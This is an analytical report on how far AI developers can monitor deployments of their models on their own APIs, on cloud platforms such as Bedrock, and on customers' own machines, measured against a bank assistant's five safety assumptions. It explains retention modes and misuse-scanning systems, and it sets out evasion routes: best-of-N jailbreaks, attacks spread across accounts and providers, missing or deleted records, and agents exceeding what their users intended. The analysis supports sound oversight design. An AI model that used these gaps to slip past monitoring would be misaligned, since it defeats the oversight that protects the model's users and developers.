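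The developer could secure A4 by running the filter itself. OpenAI already does something similar for cyber and biology misuse on GPT-5.6. Its classifiers check the output as the model generates it, sometimes pausing an answer for several seconds. A filter for account numbers could run at the same point, and the bank would then receive only answers that pass it. However, customers are allowed to see their own account numbers. To tell these from someone else's, the developer's filter would need to know which customer is asking and which accounts are theirs, and only the bank has that information.

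## What can it see when a cloud company runs the model?

If the bank moves its assistant from Anthropic's own API to Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model and Anthropic no longer receives the requests, including the system prompt, sampling settings and tool list, or sees the answers. In the summer of 2026, AWS required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it share their content with Anthropic, but it dropped this requirement around 1 September. It is harder to tell what reaches Anthropic from Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

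### Bedrock's deployment accounts

In every region where AWS offers Bedrock, it has one "model deployment account" for each developer whose models it sells. Each account is a separate area of AWS's cloud with its own access permissions. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers can't access them. After a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's training software and inference software (the code that computes answers from the weights) into the account. Because the developer has no access to the account, it can't read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and completions.

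The bank's standing instructions, or system prompt, are part of the prompt, so the developer cannot see them either. The bank could move to AWS almost without noticing this change. AWS's sample code for Claude Fable 5 uses Anthropic's own Python library with an AWS address, so the bank's engineers would change little more than the address, the key and the model's name. From then on, the system prompt would go to AWS.

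Automated abuse detection may examine each request while AWS's machines process it, but AWS's staff normally cannot see it. AWS describes Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access", which should mean that its employees cannot access customers' content. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions. If the software detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may store and review the image and report it to the authorities. Other exceptions apply to particular models.

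Unlike those models, Claude Opus 5 runs on Bedrock with zero data retention by default, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5 sharpens coding and cybersecurity work on AWS* (2026). So if the bank uses Opus 5 on Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic normally has a copy of last week's prompts.

The bank writes every prompt and receives every answer, so it can log both on its own servers. AWS recommends that customers also record API activity with CloudTrail. The bank decides whether to do either, and whether to show the developer the results. Its records may have gaps because Bedrock accepts requests at two addresses, which appear in CloudTrail under different names. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* warned that a security team that watched only the regular name would miss a change to the retention settings made through the other address.

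Some totals may still reach the developer. AWS sells Claude Fable 5 through its Marketplace as a third-party model, and the customer's bill lists the charges under the developer's name, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. When Anthropic explained its 2025 serving faults, it gave the peak share of misrouted requests on Bedrock. Such figures can help a developer find a fault, but they contain nothing about the bank's instructions.

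### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 but with additional safeguards. Anthropic required every platform offering either model to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention with other Claude models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where any single request might look like ordinary work.

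On Bedrock, customers had to consent by switching their account to a mode called provider_data_share. AWS told them that after that, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said the mode allowed AWS to retain content and share it with developers "per their requirements", and Anthropic's requirements included human review. InfoQ pointed out that with every earlier model on Bedrock, the content had stayed inside AWS's boundary.

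This let Anthropic see much more of what it needed for a safety argument, because it could check the bank's system prompt much as it can on its own API. But it might not have received everything it needed, because AWS's terms at the time covered customers' "content and metadata" without making clear whether the metadata included settings such as temperature.

Many customers thought the same change meant they were no longer getting what they had bought. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock had been valuable because it was neutral ground between companies and developers, and that AWS now merely passed the data through. According to InfoQ, Anthropic became a sub-processor, a further company that handles the customer's data, so regulated firms had to amend contracts and revisit the legal basis for their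 work. US law requires an agreement for sharing health data, and one commenter with such data had an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German practitioner called the condition a deal breaker.

Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the retained data from Anthropic, an American company. AWS is American too, so moving the records there wouldn't resolve that objection. Only keeping no records would resolve it, but then nobody could search for the attacks Anthropic had in mind.

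Three days after the launch, AWS revoked access to both models at Anthropic's request because of a US government directive on export controls, which was unrelated to retention. Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July with the same sharing condition, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A few days later, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, the model still required the provider_data_share mode before it would answer at Bedrock's second address. An answer from about July in AWS's customer forum, AWS re:Post's *Amazon Bedrock*, shows that mode as the only one the model accepted.

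AWS dropped the condition between 21 August and 2 September. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) compares AWS's service terms on those two dates and shows that AWS deleted the sentence about transferring content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection. The most likely date is 1 September, when AWS launched Fable 5.1 on Bedrock (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available*, 2026). In its news roundup of 7 September, AWS (2026) introduced a "new" mode called aws_review, in which AWS keeps the content and its own staff may review it. AWS also called provider_data_share "legacy" and stated that Bedrock does not share customers' data with the developer.

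AWS gave no reason for the change in that roundup, but Anthropic, which was revising its rule at the same time, did. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic said it had spent hundreds of hours with business customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers hold the records themselves. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz quotes an Anthropic report in which the company had expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

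Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS added Claude Fable 5.2 to Bedrock on 9 November. Under the late-November version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers using Fable 5.2 must allow review by AWS, and Anthropic receives no content, as with Fable 5 and 5.1. Bedrock's terms therefore included sharing content with Anthropic for a little over nine weeks, not counting the suspension.

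### How the retention modes work

Bedrock compares two things before it runs a request: the retention mode that the customer has chosen and the minimum mode that the model requires. AWS orders the modes from least to most permissive:

$$\text{none} < \text{default} < \text{aws\_review} < \text{provider\_data\_share}$$

Under "none", AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage. Under "default", AWS follows the model's own policy, which may let it keep content for safety purposes, but it does not send that content to the developer. The aws_review mode also lets AWS staff read what AWS has kept. The provider_data_share mode once also let AWS send the content to the developer, but it now has the same effect as aws_review. AWS left it at the top of the order so that customers who had already chosen it would not have to change anything.

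The customer can choose a mode for a project, for its whole account in a region, or both. Bedrock checks the project's setting, then the account's, then the model's default, and uses the first one that isn't "inherit". If that mode is below the model's minimum, the request does not run, and Bedrock either returns an error or lists the model as unavailable, depending on the address.

Suppose the bank's compliance department has set the whole account to "none", and the assistant's project inherits that mode. The assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.8, whose minimum is "none". An engineer changes the model name to Claude Fable 5.2, and every request fails. To use the new model, the bank could switch this one project to "aws_review" and leave the rest of the account on "none".

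| Mode of the bank's project | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Runs, AWS keeps nothing | Blocked |
| default | Runs, AWS keeps nothing | Blocked |
| aws_review | Runs, AWS keeps nothing | Runs, AWS keeps content for up to 30 days and may review it |
| provider_data_share | Runs, AWS keeps nothing | Same as aws_review |

A permissive mode gives AWS permission, which AWS uses only if the model requires it. The bank's settings could therefore show provider_data_share even though Anthropic was not receiving the assistant's conversations. An administrator can also forbid particular modes across the organisation, which blocks any model that needs them.

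This check enforces Anthropic's retention rule on customers whose requests Anthropic never sees. But the rule only requires that a record exist, and AWS uses the record to look for abuse. If the bank deleted its ban on investment recommendations, the resulting conversations would probably look harmless to AWS's software and reviewers, who have no copy of the prompt that the developer tested. Retention at AWS therefore does little for A2, even though the stored content includes the system prompt.

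The companies' documents also differ on how much AWS keeps and reads. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires retention for at least 30 days, while AWS says it keeps the content for up to 30. AWS warns on its retention page that it may review content from any request to a Fable model, but on its abuse-detection page it limits human review to requests that a classifier has flagged. Some customers can get an exemption from retention altogether. AWS considers applications for an exemption together with the developer, so Anthropic may learn which accounts have applied even though it receives none of their prompts.

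### Other models and other clouds

The retention rule for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is lighter. AWS keeps only the requests that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and searches them automatically for abuse. It exempts four models with openly published weights, and customers using the other models can apply for zero data retention. AWS shares none of the stored content with OpenAI. If a bank moved to Bedrock from OpenAI's own API, which keeps logs for 30 days by default, OpenAI, like Anthropic, would no longer see the bank's requests.

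Keeping only flagged requests gives customers some privacy but makes patterns across requests harder to find. If an attacker sends 300 variants of a prompt and the classifier finds each harmless, AWS keeps none of them for abuse detection. Anthropic's rule for the Fable models covers all traffic because of attacks like this.

Anthropic's retention guide says that customers must enable retention to use the Fable models on Google Cloud and that the stored data stays in Google Cloud. This doesn't settle who can read the data, because Anthropic could in principle have access to records on Google's machines, as it does to the data of its own service on AWS infrastructure. The uncertainty applies only to the version of Claude that Google manages, since Anthropic sees the requests to the version it operates itself. For Bedrock, by contrast, AWS states both that the content stays with AWS and that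 the developer doesn't receive it.

Microsoft Foundry customers set retention for each Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft bills and manages its cloud services. A customer with zero data retention must create a separate subscription for the Fable models. Anthropic's guide includes no promise that the stored data stays with Microsoft, so readers cannot tell from it which company holds the data.

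| Service and model | Operator | Who holds the records | Who reviews them | Content that reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 5 | AWS | Nobody, by default | Nobody, by default | None |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026 | AWS | Anthropic, and possibly AWS | Anthropic | Prompts and answers, under the terms then in force |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, since September 2026 | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS's software and sometimes its staff | None |
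| Bedrock: OpenAI's models without open weights | AWS | AWS, for flagged requests only | AWS's software | None |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable models, Google-managed version | Google | Stored in Google Cloud | Unspecified in Anthropic's guide | Unspecified in Anthropic's guide |
| Microsoft Foundry: Claude Fable models | Unspecified in Anthropic's guide | Unspecified in Anthropic's guide | Unspecified in Anthropic's guide | Unspecified in Anthropic's guide |

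The entries for Bedrock don't cover abusive images or customers with an exemption. "None" refers to prompts and answers, which AWS rules out sharing. AWS doesn't say on its pages whether it tells Anthropic when it flags a particular customer or finds a new kind of attack. A short warning could help Anthropic improve its safeguards without revealing anyone's conversations.

An attacker can also spread attempts across several companies. Someone might send a hundred variants of a prompt through Bedrock, a hundred through Google Cloud and a hundred to Anthropic directly. If each variant has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will work. But unless the companies pool their records, each has records of at most a third of the attempts.

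### What Anthropic has acknowledged

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers how its models might contribute to a catastrophe and how the company tries to prevent that. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how outsiders use Claude Opus 4.6 than about how its own staff use it. This applies to all outsiders, including customers of Anthropic's own API, not just those on cloud platforms. It matters here because two of the eight routes to sabotage that the report examines involve other organisations, namely rival AI developers and major governments. If one of these used Claude on Bedrock without retention, Anthropic would have to learn of any sabotage from someone else.

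The August report disclosed a serious monitoring failure on systems that Anthropic itself controlled. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and also switched off the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

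Anthropic could do this because it still had the raw transcripts. If a filter failed in the same way for Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic would have transcripts to search afterwards. For the Fable models, AWS could search only the last 30 days, so if a fault went unnoticed for eleven months, most of the affected traffic could no longer be searched.

Anthropic justifies the retention rule partly by arguing that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. If that is right, only the customer can detect such misuse of Opus 5 on Bedrock under the default settings. Anthropic evidently accepts this for its less capable models but not for the Fable series.

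### The five assumptions on Bedrock

| Assumption | The bank | AWS | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: tested weights and precision | Relies on AWS | Can see and control them | Knows what it delivered, but cannot inspect what is running |
| A2: tested restrictions in the system prompt | Can see and record them | Its software processes them, and it keeps a record for some models | Cannot see them |
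| A3: tested sampling settings | Can see and record them | Its software processes them | Cannot see them, but may be able to limit them in advance |
| A4: the bank's output filter on every answer | Can see and record it | Cannot see it while the bank runs the filter | Cannot see it |
| A5: no code execution among the tools | Can see the tools and their code | Its software processes the tool list, the calls and the returned results | Cannot see any of this |

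A1 is the developer's best case, since AWS starts from the files the developer supplied. But if AWS rounded the KV cache to save memory, or its machines developed a fault, the developer would depend on AWS to report it. The developer can open its own AWS account and send test questions to the model. This might reveal a fault that affects everyone, but the tests would run with the developer's system prompt, not the bank's.

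For A3, the developer can still enforce a limit that it cannot monitor. If the software it delivers rejects non-default temperatures, the bank can't raise the temperature on Bedrock either. A limit that exists only in the developer's own API doesn't apply on Bedrock unless AWS adds it. Safety filters can also carry over to cloud platforms. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic with the Fable models on every platform, and AWS's launch post says that Fable 5 passes harmful requests to the older Opus 4.8. Help Net Security notes that customers can adjust a similar fallback on Opus 5, so the developer cannot assume that it is set the same way in every deployment.

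For A2, AWS could run the hash check on the bank's system prompt and tell the developer only whether it matched. The developer would have to trust AWS's report, and A4 would still depend on the bank's word.

On A5, AWS may be able to learn more than a developer could even on its own API. The Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout explained to Observer that AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, can restrict what an agent has access to and record what it does. If the bank ran its tools there, AWS's controls could stop "get_balance" from reaching other customers' records, whatever its code contained. Van der Hout advises customers to test such controls independently when the same company supplies both the controls and the infrastructure. The bank can do that from inside its own account, but Anthropic would need the bank's permission even to look at the settings.

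## Can a developer monitor traffic whose records it does not hold?

To some extent it can. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system in which the customer can keep its own prompts and answers, software searches them for signs of misuse, and the developer receives an alert without the text. These systems are designed to detect attacks and misbehaving agents, not changes to a deployment's configuration, so the bank could delete its ban on investment recommendations without setting off an alert.

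### Misuse that shows only across requests

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack whose steps each look harmless. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Houze, speaking for OpenAI, describes requests that look like ordinary research until someone reads them together and recognises an attempted cyberattack. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because a thief with a bank employee's access key may send the kind of request the bank sends every day. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that such theft is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

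According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic has also described a real operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a longer view adds. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests look mildly suspicious, such as a question about testing whether a password works. A filter that flagged each of them would raise 10,000 alerts per million requests. Now suppose the software looks at an account's last 20 requests and flags the account only if at least five look suspicious. If requests are independent, the chance of flagging an ordinary account is

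$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{20-k}\approx 1.4\times 10^{-6}$$

If half of an attacker's requests look suspicious, the same rule would catch the attacker 99.4% of the time. But real requests are not independent, and a security engineer testing the bank's own systems could easily send five suspicious-looking requests in an afternoon, so someone has to review the alerts. An attacker who spread the 20 requests over 20 accounts would escape this rule, which is why both companies want to compare accounts as well as sessions.

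Any rule of this kind needs some record of earlier requests, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The software could in principle store only a suspicion score for each request and discard the text. But then a reviewer couldn't tell the engineer from the thief, and nobody could search old requests for a newly discovered attack.

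### What customers objected to

Anthropic first met this need with its June rule to keep Fable customers' content for 30 days. Many customers told the company that they did not object to monitoring itself but could not let Anthropic hold the data. A bank that adds a company to the list of those holding its data has to amend contracts and notify its own customers. Rules also limit who may read some of the material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, and customers wanted their own trained staff to do any review.

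Objections also came from outside regulated industries. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark with private test questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026. If the bank signs up, the service writes an encrypted record of each covered request to storage in the bank's cloud account. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank controls the encryption keys, access policies and audit logs, and must keep the records for 30 days.

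Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service then runs occasional 15-minute scans of the records with software written by Anthropic. The software checks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

When the software flags transcripts, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case" (unrelated to the safety arguments of the same name). The alert gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' identifiers, but not their text. The bank's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi. Customers' staff cannot read the encrypted records directly, according to Exame, so the reviewers presumably need the bank's own logs or a separate tool.

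In its September announcement, Anthropic mentioned only flags that go to the customer. Turow has since said that Anthropic gets an alert too, though it can't open the related data. AWS stopped sharing Bedrock customers' content with Anthropic around the start of September, so on Bedrock Anthropic could learn from such an alert of an attack it might otherwise have missed. On its own API, the system lets Anthropic see less than the June rule did, because its staff can no longer read a flagged conversation or search old ones by hand.

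The public beta opened on 23 November to eligible customers of Bedrock, Google Cloud, Claude Platform on AWS and Anthropic's own platform. Microsoft Foundry is to follow. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the almost twelve weeks between the announcement and the beta. It had argued that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was not enough, yet it accepted roughly that arrangement for these customers. Either Anthropic thought the risk was tolerable for a short time or it gave way to commercial pressure, and the announcement supports both readings.

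### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. OpenAI began rolling it out in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). As in Anthropic's system, software looks for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

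OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. If the bank thinks the alert is mistaken, it can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations. To clear itself, the bank may therefore have to show OpenAI material it had meant to keep private. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI gave few details in August about how it would handle false positives.

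The system comes in two forms. With zero data retention, the customer has to set up storage that it controls. With Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. OpenAI reserves the right to move particular customers to Private Retention for some models after written notice. OpenAI announced in August that customers would control the keys to content stored on its infrastructure. On its November data-controls page, OpenAI says that the logs are encrypted but does not say who holds the keys.

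OpenAI refers customers to a setup guide and a white paper for the technical details. It does not say in the announcement or on the data-controls page where the scanning software runs, or whether a customer can use remote attestation to check which software is running.

### Trusting the software that reads the records

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that promising employees can't see a record is different from promising the company's systems can't. The developer's software has to decrypt an encrypted record to search it for misuse, wherever the record is stored. The bank's privacy then depends on what that software sends out, and whoever controls its updates could change that. In early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria for flagging a conversation. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely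 workable and the difficulty is verifying it.

At USENIX Security 2026, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team described how confidential computing and remote attestation could support safety checks without routine human access. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that these technologies would give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the developer wants to change the scanner as soon as it learns of a new attack, while the bank wants to know that the scanner is still the one it approved.

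A related OpenAI product, Private Inference, goes further by keeping prompts and answers hidden from OpenAI while the model processes them. OpenAI began testing it with a few customers in November, using what it calls "attested confidential environments", according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Even under zero data retention, OpenAI can currently check a system prompt as the request arrives. If Private Inference works as described, OpenAI could do this only by running the check inside the protected environment.

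### Would either system notice a broken assumption?

Both systems help as little with A2 as retention at AWS does. If a product manager at the bank deleted the ban on investment recommendations, the records would probably contain the changed system prompt, but the software would raise no alert because it is designed to detect attacks.

For the other assumptions, the records may not even contain the evidence:

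| Assumption | What the stored records might show | Would an alert report a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: tested weights and precision | Perhaps the model's name, but not its precision | No |
| A2: tested restrictions in the system prompt | The system prompt | Only if the conversations then look like serious misuse |
| A3: tested sampling settings | Unclear, since Exame's account mentions only prompts, answers and reasoning | No |
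| A4: the bank's output filter on every answer | The answer before the bank filters it | No |
| A5: no code execution among the tools | The tool list and the calls, if the record holds the whole context | Possibly, if the assistant does more than the user intended |

A5 does best because its failure can lead to the kind of behaviour the software is designed to detect. If a malicious message got the assistant to run a script that copied customer data, the calls might look like an attack. But the alert would come after the copying, and a harmless-looking "get_balance" tool that secretly ran the script on the bank's server would leave little trace in the records.

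Both systems also leave the detailed investigation to the customer. This works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals the bank's credentials, for example, the bank wants to catch the thief. But the bank might not report a system prompt that it changed itself. The developer's own alert makes it harder for the bank to ignore a flagged attack, but it contains only a category and a severity, so the developer can't check the bank's explanation.

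OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. A developer could cite such monitoring in a safety case as a reason to expect to learn of some attacks. It would still need other evidence about the bank's restrictions, sampling settings and output filter.

### Adding a report on the configuration

A developer could extend the scan to cover A2 and A3. The operator would write the model version, sampling settings and tool list into each record as it processed the request. The operator should do this rather than the bank, because the operator's machines use those values and the bank could enter false ones. The scanning software would compare each record with the configuration that the developer tested and send the developer only totals, for example that 9,990 of last week's 10,000 requests matched.

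The totals would reveal nothing about individual customers, but the developer would see from them whenever the bank changed its product, and the bank might object to that. The bank and the developer would also need new terms, because Anthropic currently limits the use of the records to automated safety monitoring, and a check on investment advice may not count as that.

The software would also raise false alarms. If it required an exact match, it would treat a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt as a breach. A language model could instead judge whether the restrictions were still in force, but the developer could not read the prompt to check that judgment.

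For A4, the bank's filter could write a receipt for every answer it checked, and the scan could look for answers without one. This would catch a filter that had crashed, but not a bank whose software issued receipts for answers it never checked.

### When the records are incomplete

A developer can conclude little from a scan that flags nothing if some of the records are missing. Exame reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, coverage on Anthropic's own platform applies to requests made through the Messages API in an environment set up for the new safeguards. It does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review, so its scan may never have a full record.

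Missing records can quickly weaken a search for patterns. For example, a rule that flags accounts with at least five suspicious requests will catch an attacker who sends ten if the records are complete. If each request has only a 50% chance of being recorded, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 62%, and if each has a 30% chance, it falls to 15%. The developer could lower the threshold to compensate, but the rule would then flag more innocent accounts.

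Records can also disappear after the service has written them. The customer controls the storage, so an administrator could delete an embarrassing week, or a badly set cleanup rule could remove everything after seven days instead of 30. The operator could detect this without keeping any prompts by linking the records in a chain of hashes. For each record $r_i$ it would compute

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

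where $H$ is a hash function, so each value depends on every record before it. If the operator kept the values from the start and end of the 30-day window, the scanner could recompute the chain, and a deleted or altered record would produce a different final value. The developer would learn that something was missing, though not what it was. Neither company mentioned a completeness check of this kind in its announcement.

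The service could also refuse any request whose record it failed to write. That would prevent some gaps in the records, but the bank's assistant would then stop working whenever the storage failed.

None of this reveals traffic the service never handled. If the bank sent half its customers' questions to another company's model, or through an account without the safeguards, the monitored account would still have all its records and the chain would still be intact.

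## What is left to observe when the weights run on the customer's machines?

The developer can observe very little. If the bank downloads openly published weights and runs its assistant on its own servers, the developer can't see the system prompt, sampling settings, filters or tools. If the bank licenses a model to run on its own premises, as Google allows with Gemini, the developer may be able to confirm which software is running, but can't see what the bank has told the model to do. A developer can partly make up for this by testing, before release, how much harm the model could do in the worst configuration. It can also refuse to let the model run on systems it can't monitor.

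### Published weights and licensed weights

OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and many models from DeepSeek and Mistral have published weights. Anyone with the weights file can copy it, train the model further and run it on machines the developer doesn't know about. The file consists of numbers, so any usage data has to come from the software that runs the model, and the customer chooses that software.

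Licensed weights come with a contract and sometimes with a technical lock. In April 2025, Shirodkar (2025), who heads Google Distributed Cloud, announced that customers would be able to run Gemini on their own premises, in either a connected version or an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. The air-gapped version became generally available that August, while the connected one was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). TechTarget noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models this way at the time. Mistral and Cohere also sell private deployments.

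The connected version of Gemini runs only on hardware that Google has certified. Google Cloud's *How it works* says the model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the computer. These virtual machines need a constant internet connection so that remote attestation can keep confirming which software they run. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the hardware as "Google-managed", although it is connected to the customer's network. So the bank could have the machine in its own basement without being its only operator.

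The sellers promise that this arrangement does not expose the bank's conversations. Cirrascale, which sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, tells customers that their data never leaves their infrastructure. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, NVIDIA's confidential computing keeps outsiders from viewing prompts and protects the model from tampering. If Google checks the attestation itself, it could learn, without reading any prompts, that the approved software is running. But the bank would still have to trust Google's software, which processes the prompts inside the protected memory.

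Google cannot receive live reports from an air-gapped machine. It knows what it delivered and to whom, and it may learn more when it supplies an update or the customer asks for help.

### What serving software reports

To run published weights, the bank needs serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. A popular choice is vLLM, an open-source program that sends usage statistics by default. The sample record in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* comes from a machine in Google's cloud with two NVIDIA L4 chips. It includes the following details about the model:

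| Field | Value in the sample record | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| model_architecture | OPTForCausalLM | The model's general design |
| dtype | torch.float16 | 16-bit numbers |
| quantization | null | No quantisation method selected |
| kv_cache_dtype | auto | Format of the KV cache left on automatic |
| enable_lora | false | No support for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights |

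These fields are relevant to A1, including the precision of the KV cache, but the record only identifies the model's design and not its particular weights. If the bank retrained gpt-oss to recommend its own funds and saved the result as an ordinary weights file, all five fields could stay the same. The record also contains no system prompts, sampling settings, output filters or tools.

The statistics are also of limited use for a safety case because they go to the vLLM project rather than the model's developer. The project publishes a cleaned, aggregated part of them. OpenAI or Meta could learn from these totals roughly how people run a type of model, but not how the bank runs its assistant.

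The bank can switch the reports off by setting one of three environment variables or by creating a file called do_not_track. vLLM's source code shows that the program sends a first report and then a short message every ten minutes, and that it keeps running if it can't reach the server. If the bank's firewall blocks outgoing traffic, the assistant works normally and the project receives no reports, even if the bank hasn't opted out. A lack of reports could therefore mean that the bank opted out, blocked the traffic, chose other software or never ran the model.

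Text Generation Inference, a serving program from the AI company Hugging Face, also reports usage statistics by default, but only when it runs in a Docker container, a common way to package software. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, it sends a message at startup, every 15 minutes while running, and at shutdown. The sample data includes the graphics chip's temperature, which does not help with A3. The operator can turn off all of this reporting with one option at launch.

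Hugging Face also receives a message when someone starts a training run with TRL, its library for training models further. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the message gives the type of training and the model's architecture, such as "llama", if the library recognises them. Since the statistics are anonymous, they might show that retraining Llama models is common, but not that the bank had done it.

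### Traces outside the bank

A site that distributes weights can count downloads, but the count is a poor measure of use. The bank might download a model once and copy it to 200 servers, while someone else's automated test downloads the same file every night. Licensed software could contact the seller regularly to confirm that the customer has paid, which would show that a copy was active but reveal nothing about the bank's instructions.

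Some people publish the models they have altered, such as the several "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek models mentioned in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). A developer can download these versions and measure how their behaviour differs from the original's. It can't do this with copies that people keep private, and an attacker has good reason to keep one private.

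If a product is public, the developer can also test it by using it. If a bank announced that its assistant ran on Llama, someone at Meta could open an account and ask the assistant about investments. Outsiders can also run statistical tests on a host's answers to look for signs that the model has changed. But both methods give only indirect evidence about the system prompt and settings, and the bank might never say which model it uses.

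The developer may also hear about failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ways the company might detect a safety incident, including reports from users, regulators and the press, and reviews of activity outside its own platform. None of these requires access to the traffic, but they usually work only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A customer who received bad investment advice would probably complain to the bank, without knowing which company had trained the model.

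It is therefore nearly true that the developer of a model with published weights sees nothing of a private deployment. For the bank's five assumptions, the developer's position is as follows:

| Assumption | Published weights on the bank's servers | Gemini on the bank's site, connected | Gemini on the bank's site, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: tested weights and precision | Cannot check, and the bank can alter the weights | Can probably check through attestation | Knows what it delivered, but gets no live confirmation |
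| A2: tested restrictions in the system prompt | Cannot see | Cannot see, if the sellers' privacy promises hold | Cannot see |
| A3: tested sampling settings | Cannot see or limit | Cannot see, but could set limits in its own software | Cannot see, but could set limits in its own software |
| A4: the bank's output filter on every answer | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| A5: no code execution among the tools | Cannot see | Cannot see | Cannot see |

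A licence improves the developer's position mainly on A1 and A3. It also gives the developer a customer to negotiate with, so Google could require the bank by contract to submit its system prompt for approval or let an auditor inspect its filter. The developer of a model with published weights can put conditions in the licence, but it may not know that the bank is using the model.

### Testing the worst case before release

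A developer that can't find out which configuration is running can try to show that no configuration is too dangerous. Let $C$ be every configuration an attacker could build with a given budget, $R(c)$ the risk from configuration $c$, and $r$ the highest risk the developer accepts. The claim is then

$$\max_{c \in C} R(c) \le r$$

To argue this, the developer now needs an assumption about what attackers can do and a test that comes close to the maximum, rather than A1 to A5.

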